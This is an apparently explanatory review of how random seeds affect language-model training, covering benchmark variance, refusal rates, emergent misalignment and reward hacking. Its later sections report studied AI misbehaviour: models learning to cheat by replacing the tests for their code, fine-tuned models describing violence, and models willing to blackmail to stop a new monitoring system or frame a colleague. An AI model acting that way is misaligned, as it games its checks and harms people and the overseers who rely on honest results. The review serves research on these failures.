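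Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and none of the 40 smaller models failed in this way, so it is hard to say how common such failures are or whether they depend on size. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports a failure in a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, where one of three seeds diverged under one of the training methods compared. Such failures show up in the training loss and in ordinary test scores, unlike the differences in the previous section.

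### Do larger models become more alike?

Answers to multiple-choice questions are a coarse measure, because two models can pick the same option with very different confidence. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full list of probabilities that each Pythia model gives to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models with probabilities p and q is

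KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose only two words can come next. If one model gives each a probability of 0.5 and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The researchers averaged this over pairs of models and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases.

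| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Very little; all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | How to use the preceding text better |

The third phase is surprising because the models become less alike even as they get better at predicting text, with the loss falling throughout training. This is possible because at step 256 their predictions are similar but rather poor, simply matching the overall frequency of each word. The models then learn to use context, but each starts with different parts of it.

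In the last phase, runs with different seeds became more similar again, and this happened faster in larger models. Runs of the smallest models hardly became more similar and ended training about as far apart as they began. Fehlauer and colleagues note that this phase starts at about the time when models learn to pick up patterns from earlier in the same text. Based only on this timing, they suggest that the ability may also stabilize training.

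Agreement also depended on the word. The models converged on common words and on function words such as "the", but diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they started.

The study used only five of the ten seeds and a small sample of English text. One of the five was seed 3, which had failed at 410 million weights. If anything, including seed 3 should have made the largest models look less alike, so it probably does not explain why they converged faster.

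Averages over many tokens can still hide large differences in particular abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks the scores of different seeds form two groups, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did not. Suppose 20% of runs score 90 and the other 80% score 30. The average is 42, a score that no run gets. If the share of successful runs rises gradually to 80% as models get larger, the average rises smoothly to 78, although each run still either succeeds or fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same kind of randomness in the Pythia models, with ten seeds per size. In those models, an ability appears suddenly when a model learns which earlier words to attend to for that task.

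Larger models may therefore differ less from run to run on tasks that nearly every run learns, but still differ on tasks that only some runs learn. Runs differ most on a task when about half of them succeed at it. Larger models reach that success rate on harder tasks, so increasing model size does not necessarily remove the variation.

### Ten runs with 7 billion weights

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported the most expensive experiment of this kind in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens, using the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. The runs differed only in their initial weights, with the same data in the same order. The table shows some of the results. The third column gives the standard deviation between runs, averaged over 21 checkpoints. The last column gives the standard deviation due to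 the choice of questions, calculated by dividing the paper's 95% margins by 1.96.

| Test (number of questions) | Average score | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Standard deviation from choice of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a sentence ending (10,042) | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (11,313) | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Big Bench Hard, mixed reasoning (6,511) | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
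| ARC-Challenge, science (1,165) | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval, programming (164) | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA, cause and effect (100) | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.23 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between runs is generally well below the 95% margin, but they compare one standard deviation between runs with a margin of nearly two standard deviations. When one standard deviation is used for both, the runs varied about as much as the choice of questions would explain on TriviaQA, and more than that on Big Bench Hard, where two runs of this recipe would typically differ by about a point. These differences are still small, and by Jordan's argument, some of the spread would appear even if all ten models were equally good.

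The spread stayed roughly constant as the models improved, so Madaan and colleagues suggest that their estimates may also hold for longer training. But these models were weak by current standards. They solved 4% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and scored at chance level on the usual multiple-choice format of MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. The experiment therefore cannot show how much runs differ in the more advanced abilities that people now use.

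Other results for models of intermediate size are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that test accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed, although scores on HellaSwag were again fairly stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a group of tests, but their scores on a separate grammar test spanned 1.6 points. Averaging over many tests makes runs look more alike than they are on individual tests.

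### What nobody has measured

These results give some reason to expect that larger models will vary less in their average scores and in their predictions of ordinary text. But the evidence that runs with different seeds converge faster in larger models covers only models of up to 410 million weights, so applying it to a model with 400 billion would mean extrapolating about a thousandfold. No public study appears to have repeated the pretraining of a model close to that size.

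Cost is the obvious reason that pretraining is rarely repeated. According to Chang and colleagues, each of the ten 7-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* describes repeating pretraining with independent seeds as uncommon even for models that are much cheaper to train, and cites two recent comparisons of training methods at 1 to 8 billion weights that used one run per method.

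Madaan and colleagues tested their ten models on knowledge, reasoning and programming, but did not turn them into assistants. They also did not release the models, as van der Wal and colleagues point out, so nobody else can check whether the ten would refuse the same requests after identical post-training.

### Refusals and the fine-tuning seed

The same checkpoint can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. How often this happens depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same harmful requests repeatedly and found that their decisions flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Researchers need to separate this variation within a single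 checkpoint from the effect of the training seed.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an ordinary user fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion, each on two general collections of questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. For each combination of model and collection, they used five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and scored its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled, as labeled by another language model.

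Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so a researcher using any one of the seeds would have reached the same conclusion. The size of the effect varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through one of the collections scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, which means the second model fulfilled about 40 more of the 440 requests.

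The seed may not account for all of that gap. The two scores appear to come from tests at temperature 0.7, where random sampling adds noise. For a score near 0.78 on 440 requests, sampling could add a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. With that much noise, the highest and lowest scores among five equally harmful models would differ by about 4.6 points on average. Sampling alone would rarely produce a nine-point gap, but this gap was the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so it is better read as the upper end of the seed's effect than as a typical effect.

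Run-to-run variation also affected a comparison of sampling temperature, which is set after training. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that Fraser and colleagues could have reached a different conclusion if they had trained only one model.

### One hundred and fifty assistants

Fraser and colleagues varied only the last stage of training. Chang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the pretraining data, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. They used DataDecide, a public collection of base models that includes three pretraining runs, with different seeds, for each of 25 datasets. Each model has 1 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers post-trained every base model twice, with the same safety examples in a different order, which produced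 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 assistants.

They then gave each assistant 3,212 adversarial prompts that it should refuse and sampled 20 answers to each. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, which gave a non-refusal rate for every model on every prompt. To see how alike two models were, the researchers correlated the two models' rates across the prompts. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt.

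With only 20 answers per prompt, the rates are noisy, and even a model compared with itself would not reach 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation r by the models' reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ is the correlation one would expect between two separate sets of 20 answers from the same model. On one of the datasets, for example, assistants built on the same base model had an average observed correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, and 0.930/0.945 is about 0.984. Averaged over all 25 datasets, the corrected correlations were as follows.

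| What the two assistants share | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. The prompts a model refuses therefore depend much more on its pretraining run than on which of these datasets it was trained on.

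These runs would have looked nearly the same on standard benchmarks. Across the 25 datasets, the base models' average score on ten such benchmarks had a standard deviation between seeds of only about 0.6 points.

The correlations of 0.811 and 0.779 are high partly because the prompts include some that nearly all models refuse and some that nearly all comply with, so any two assistants will agree to some extent. On 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate and remove much of this shared pattern. The gap between assistants from the same base model and assistants from separate runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

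In the BERT experiments with HANS, by contrast, fine-tuning caused more of the disagreement than pretraining did. One reason may be that fine-tuning BERT usually starts a small classifier from random weights, whereas the post-training seed here changes only the order of the examples.

### How often a model refuses

Correlations show whether models refuse the same prompts, but not whether they refuse equally often. If one model's refusal rate is exactly 10 percentage points higher than another's on every prompt, their correlation is still 1. Two models can also have the same overall refusal rate and disagree about every prompt, if one refuses the first half of a list and the other refuses the second half.

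Chang and colleagues therefore also analyzed each model's average non-refusal rate, which ranged from 21% to 36% across the 150 models after correction for the judge's errors. They divided the variance in this rate among the three things they had changed.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model (pretraining run) | 32% | 16% to 59% |
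| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The dataset seems to matter much more here than it did for the choice of prompts. By the point estimates, about half of the variance still comes from differences between models trained on the same data. But the intervals are so wide that the pretraining run could easily account for more of the variance than the dataset does.

The post-training seed accounts for 19% of this variance even though it hardly changes which prompts a model refuses. It seems mainly to make a model refuse somewhat more or less often overall. The researchers saw the same effect when they tried to reproduce the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, a public model. They changed only the seed for its preference training, the stage that trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones. Across three seeds, refusal rates differed by 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the set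 of prompts. Repeating the training with the same seeds changed the rates by at most 1.6 points. The differences between seeds are consistent with the variation Fraser and colleagues found.

### The same seed gives a different model

Chang and colleagues tested whether the pretraining seed explains why assistants built on one base model are so alike. They repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed and data order, and confirmed that the initial weights matched the original exactly. They then post-trained each new base model with four seeds and compared the resulting assistants with those from the three original runs on the same dataset.

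| What the two assistants share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between separate runs and a shared base model. The difference in hardware does not explain this, because the two new runs used the same type of GPU and the same software, yet their correlation with each other was 0.851, only slightly higher than either's correlation with the original.

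Two training runs with the same seed soon diverge because the seed doesn't control rounding errors. In test runs with the same seed, the weights differed by a few parts per million after one step and by about 2% after 100. By the end of pretraining, the first repeat was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that training is most sensitive at the start. The result applies to the way developers usually train on GPUs, but not to training with fully deterministic arithmetic. Assistants from one base model are therefore alike because they inherit the same trained weights.

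In two further runs, the researchers combined the initial weights of one original run with the data order of another. Models that shared either of these were not detectably more alike than models that shared neither. The correlation between assistants was 0.822 if their base models shared only their initial weights, 0.822 if they shared only the data order, and 0.823 if they shared neither.

It is unclear whether sharing both makes runs slightly more alike, as the gap between 0.844 and 0.814 suggests. All three pairs of runs with the same seed were more alike than any of the three pairs with different seeds, but there were only six comparisons among five runs. On harmless requests the order was reversed, with a correlation of 0.819 for the same seed and 0.851 for different seeds.

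Post-training was much easier to repeat. The researchers post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base models and with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the work among GPUs. The corrected correlation between the old and new versions was 0.9999. Differences in rounding changed the weights but had almost no effect on which prompts the models refused. A developer can apparently recreate an assistant's refusals quite closely if they have kept the base model, but not if they have kept only the recipe and the seed.

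### Limits of the refusal study

The most obvious weakness is the automatic judge. It labeled 52.8% of answers as non-refusals, but the researchers estimate from a hand-labeled sample that the true figure is about 27.8%. The judge missed few real non-refusals but mislabeled many refusals as compliance. Such errors could exaggerate the main result, because assistants from one base model often write nearly identical answers, and the judge would make the same mistake on each of them.

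To check the judge's labels, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for assistants that shared a base model than for those that did not. By the judge's labels for the same answers, the difference was 0.203. Neither figure is corrected for sampling noise. The hand-labeled difference has a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but the judge may have inflated it.

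All the base models also come from one family with one architecture, and nearly all the assistants went through the same post-training. When the researchers replaced the safety examples with others for one dataset, the gap between shared and separate base models hardly changed (0.178 compared with 0.175). The gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. The drop at the largest size is consistent with larger models being more alike, but three runs at each of three sizes are too few to establish a trend, let alone predict the gap for a model hundreds of times larger.

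The study also left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in post-training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that later training stages can bring out differences that are invisible earlier. They made six copies of one partly pretrained checkpoint and trained each on different text for a final 500 million tokens, or 0.1% to 1% of the amount already used to train the model. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the six were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same further training then produced very different results across the copies, both with preference training and with reinforcement learning. The copies differed in their training text and not just in their seeds, so the experiment does not show that chance alone would have this effect. It does show that two models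 can refuse equally often after fine-tuning and still respond very differently to the next stage of training.

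## Do identical recipes differ in reward hacking and misalignment?

In some experiments, runs of the same recipe differ in whether the model learns to reward hack at all. When researchers trained a small model ten times on the same coding problems, it learned to cheat in six runs and not in the other four. The evidence on emergent misalignment is more limited because most models in the main study have only two runs each. In that study, the choice of model or training data matters more than the random seed. In other experiments, a change to the reward shifts behavior so much that the seed hardly matters.

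### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Betley and colleagues (2025) first described emergent misalignment after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by talking about killing people or taking over the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers picked afterward as interesting, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance.

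In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether the effect holds across models and seeds. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code for comparison. They used two seeds per model, but one model has results for only one seed. Each fine-tuned model then completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

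The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code, for the 11 models with two seeds.

| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed | Seeds with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
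| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 |

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with just one seed.

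The data are too noisy to show that the seed decided the outcome for those three models, because none of the differences between seeds is clearly larger than measurement noise. Llama-3.1-70B only just missed the significance threshold with its first seed (p = 0.051), which implies a standard error of about 0.5. If the second result is equally precise, the difference of 1.07 between the two seeds has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be chance. The same calculation gives a difference of 0.95 with a standard error of about 1.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, and 0.66 with a standard error of about 0.4 for Qwen3-30B-Base.

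Across the 11 models in the table, the typical standard deviation between two seeds of the same model is 0.53 points, while the standard deviation between the models' averages is 1.25 points. The seed figure is probably higher than the variation from insecure-code training alone, because it also includes noise in the scores and variation in the secure-code model used for comparison in each entry.

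The training data matter even more. Insecure code caused significant misalignment in 7 of the 23 combinations of model and seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, it caused significant misalignment in all 12 models. The results differ partly because the test includes questions about harm and human safety, which are closer to bad medical advice than to bad code.

The seed may have more influence on when problems appear. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint before a model became significantly misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%.

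The runs differed more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned the whole coding task before its truthfulness fell significantly, while in the other it had learned only 6% of the task by then. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 93% and 0%. Stopping training early would therefore have worked well for one seed of each model and failed for the other. Some of this difference may also be noise, since a small change in a score can move the point at which a drop becomes significant.

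### Other ways to vary the training

Researchers can also look for different outcomes by changing the training procedure while keeping the data fixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the size of each update. They tested whether any schedule would teach the model the advice without making it broadly misaligned.

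In most of the experiments, models that had learned the training data better were also more misaligned, so a run could look safer just because it had learned less. To rule this out, the researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score among those pairs.

This difference shrank steadily as the researchers evaluated the models on more answers. Sampling noise halves with four times as many answers, whereas a real difference would level off at its true size. They found no strong run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. They varied schedules, not seeds, and used one model and one dataset, so a rare seed could still give a better result. But the finding suggests checking whether two seeds that differ in misalignment learned the training data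 equally well.

Researchers can also mistake the effect of an unintended difference between datasets for a property of the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first phase made the model misaligned, but about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second risky phase, as if the safe advice had given it lasting protection. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiment did not measure differences between seeds.

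### Some runs learn to cheat and others do not

Reward hacking gives clearer evidence about seeds, because researchers can study it in models small enough to train many times. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes training a model with 4 billion weights on programming problems, where it could replace the tests for its own code. The researchers used ten seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. On hard problems, all ten runs ended up hacking more often than they solved problems correctly. When the researchers mixed in easier problems, six of the ten did. Doubling the length of training on the easier mix made little difference, so the other four probably didn't just need more time. Ten runs are too few for a firm comparison, since a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time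 if the two sets of problems had the same effect.

Exploration probably explains the split between the ten runs on the easier mix, since training can only reinforce a hack that the model happens to try. The formula for the chance of seeing a rare outcome in n runs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a single run samples a hack at least once in n attempts, where p is the chance of a hack on each attempt. Wong and colleagues sampled 256 attempts at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. For a run of that length, the formula gives the following results for three invented values of p.

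| Chance that one attempt uses the hack | Chance that the run ever samples it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |

Nearly every run finds the first hack, but few find the last one. Runs differ most when the expected number of discoveries is close to one.

After a run finds a hack, training can amplify it quickly. Wong and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage:

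advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem that it can't solve, and one of them passes by cheating. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of 3.9, so training strongly reinforces cheating. If the problem is easier and seven other attempts solve it honestly, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The cheating attempt then gets an advantage of only 1, the same as each honest solution. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that the model hacked less when its training included easier problems.

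Reinforcing hacks also makes the model hack more often, which gives training more hacks to reinforce. This loop stops when the model hacks on every attempt in a group and gets the same reward each time, because all the advantages are then zero. A run therefore tends to end with the model hacking on almost all attempts or almost none. In the *Shallow Beliefs* runs where the model learned to hack, it did so on about 100% of attempts by the end.

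In real training, however, the probability of a hack changes as the model learns, and discovering a hack once by chance may not establish the behavior if later updates discourage it.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) made the largest collection of such runs in *SimHack*, with 325 runs of 33 recipes on models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. They recorded the step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks, and found that it varied between runs of the same recipe. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median step for five other runs, the prediction was off by 24% on average. A developer who stops training at a fixed step could therefore see hacks reach half of attempts in one run but not in another, even if both runs would reach that level with more training.

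Some of their other results also fit the exploration account. Sampling more attempts per problem made hacking take over earlier, presumably because the model had more chances to find a rare hack. The rate of hacking before training did not reliably predict when hacking would take over, and a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the halfway mark. Putting easy problems first made hacking take over earlier, which seems to conflict with the benefit of easier problems in the other study. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

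### Runs that hack and become misaligned

A seed that leads a model to hack may also lead it to become misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague. The average rose in runs that learned to hack but not in runs that never did.

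The runs that hacked also differed from one another. Five of them had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. In four other runs, the researchers tried to prevent this misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Those runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents seem to have increased misalignment.

The two groups of scores do not overlap, which is strong evidence, for so few runs, that the documents made a difference. If they had made none, the four highest scores would all fall in the group of four by chance once in 126 times (p = 0.008), because there are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone greatly increased the rate of blackmail. The groups still differed without the blackmail measure (p = 0.016).

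The size of the effect is much less certain. If the researchers had trained only one model of each kind, they could have found a difference as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.30, depending on the seeds.

### When the method matters more than the seed

Some effects are so large that one run of each recipe would reveal them. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights to write programs. One recipe gave full reward to any program that passed the tests with small inputs, even if it was slow. The other required programs to pass all the tests, including ones with large inputs. The researchers ran each recipe with three seeds.

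| Result | Small tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark problems solved | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |
| Hard problems: ran out of time or memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between seeds. The looser reward doubled the rate of programs that ran out of time or memory, raising it by 8.6 points, while the rate varied by only about one point between seeds. Three seeds give a crude estimate of the spread, but even if the true spread were twice as large, comparing one run of each recipe would nearly always rank the recipes correctly. The same pattern appeared in a model with 7 billion weights, although its scores varied somewhat more between seeds.

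This is compatible with the all-or-nothing results because the behavior is different. A model learning to program doesn't need a lucky discovery to write a slow solution. Every run probably samples many slow programs from the start, and the reward only changes how common they are. Chance has less influence when training averages over many examples of a behavior than when the outcome depends on finding a rare one.

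Even for hacks that a model has to discover, the recipe can matter more than the seed. Deng and colleagues tried eight ways of ordering the training problems. Hacking became dominant 97% later on average with the four orders designed to delay it than with the other four. That difference is large compared with their 24% error in predicting one set of runs from another with the same recipe. In *Shallow Beliefs*, telling models during training that hacking was acceptable kept the misalignment scores of those that hacked close to the scores of models that never hacked.

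Variation between seeds can also hide a method's effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning objectives, one that rewarded accuracy and one meant to make a model's reasoning more faithful. It measured how much the model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. Three runs with the accuracy objective gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and three with the faithfulness objective gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness average is 0.056 higher, but the accuracy runs alone differ by up to 0.180. If only the third seed of each had been trained, the accuracy objective would have appeared to work better.

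### How few runs there are

Most of these results rest on between two and ten runs per recipe, and the largest models have the fewest.

| Study | Largest model repeated (billions of weights) | Runs per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 4 | 10 |
| Deng and colleagues, main tests | 4 | 10 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 | 3 |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | 70 | 4 or 5 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 671 | 2 |

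The absence of a behavior in a few runs is weak evidence that the recipe rarely produces it. If neither of two runs shows the behavior, the recipe could still produce it in up to 78% of runs (95% confidence). That limit falls to 45% after five such runs and 26% after ten. The six models that showed no emergent misalignment with either seed might therefore show it with a third.

Some studies provide even less evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on preventing reward hacking in a simple game. Most of its pilot results come from one seed, and training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original. The paper notes that hacking may have been absent partly because the agents had learned too little to do anything well.

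Computing time explains much of this. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model, in the setting they repeated, took about 11,000 GPU-hours on a newer type of GPU.

No public study appears to have repeated a frontier model's full training, or even its full reinforcement learning stage, and compared how often the resulting models cheat or act against their developers' intentions. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to a repeated run of a very large model, but it repeated only a short, 43-step fine-tuning stage from the same starting checkpoint.

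We can't tell from the small experiments how much such runs would differ. A longer run samples many more attempts, so hacks that appear in only some small runs might appear in every large one. But larger models also train on more complex tasks, which may contain rarer loopholes, and which of those a model finds could still depend on chance.

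## How do developers choose among runs?

In the best-documented cases, developers post-trained a model using several different recipes, tested the results and released the version they preferred. Developers can afford to choose between runs that differ only in the seed when the models are small, but no public account appears to describe a developer pretraining a frontier model several times and keeping the best run.

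### What the options have in common

"Picking the best model" can mean different things, depending on what the developer varied.

| Choice among | What the options share | What differs | Cost of one more option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The recipe | Chance events in training | Another run |
| Checkpoints of one run | The recipe and the run | How far training has gone | Storage and testing |
| Post-training variants | The base model | Data, rewards or settings in post-training | Another post-training run |
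| Recipes tried at small scale | Usually the model size | Any other part of the recipe | A small run |

When BERT's developers at Google fine-tuned its large version on small datasets, training was sometimes unstable. They therefore ran fine-tuning several times from the same pretrained weights with different random seeds, and kept the model with the best validation score. Most of the benefit probably came from avoiding failed runs. Among successful runs, the best score may just be due to luck, as Jordan found with image classifiers.

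Checkpoints of one run require almost no extra compute, because training produces them anyway. Choosing among them mostly means deciding when to stop training. This choice can affect behavior as well as test scores, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with emergent misalignment.

Post-training variants start from the same base model. Chang and colleagues found that assistants built on the same base model refuse nearly the same prompts if only the order of the post-training examples differs. A developer who wants real variety therefore has to change the data or the rewards, and most of the variants described below seem to differ in this way.

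Developers use small-scale trials to choose a recipe. They discard the small models and train the winning recipe again at full size, with new random choices. If a small run won because of a lucky seed, the large model doesn't get that advantage. The developer may also have picked the wrong recipe, which is easy to do when changing the recipe affects results less than changing the seed, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found with their Greek models.

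### Why developers rarely choose among pretraining seeds

The main reason is cost. Training a hundred of the small maze agents described earlier would take less than three days on one GPU, but pretraining a large language model is far more expensive.

Pretraining takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Madaan and colleagues' models, with 7 billion weights and trained on 210 billion tokens, each took about 15,000 hours on an A100 GPU. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the K2-Horizon team used, would need about 10 × 71 = 710 times as much, or roughly 11 million hours. On 10,000 of these GPUs, one run would take about six weeks and ten runs would take more than a year. Newer chips are faster, but the largest models also have many more weights.

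A developer would probably gain little by training a model ten times and choosing the best run, since the scores of Madaan and colleagues' ten runs were so close. A developer with enough computing power for ten runs would usually do better to train a larger model or use more data.

It's hard to tell early in training which run will be best, so it's difficult to save compute by starting ten runs and quickly dropping the weaker ones. In the Pythia experiments, early signs identified only runs that were failing.

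Post-training is cheaper to repeat than pretraining, although reinforcement learning is making it more expensive. A large company can afford many post-training runs, but it can use each one to try a new reward or dataset as well as a new seed. It then also learns something about the recipe, although with only one run per recipe it can't easily tell whether a result came from the change or from chance.

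### Meta's 27 private variants

The clearest evidence that a large developer tested many versions of a model before a release comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organizers turn the votes into a score for each model. If one model leads another by 100 points, users are expected to prefer it about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

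*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the organizers of Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately under code names and publish only the score they liked best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and competes with the companies they criticize.

To find the private models, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, asking the models who had made them. The answers are not fully reliable, since some of the organizers' own test systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers identified 27 private models from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

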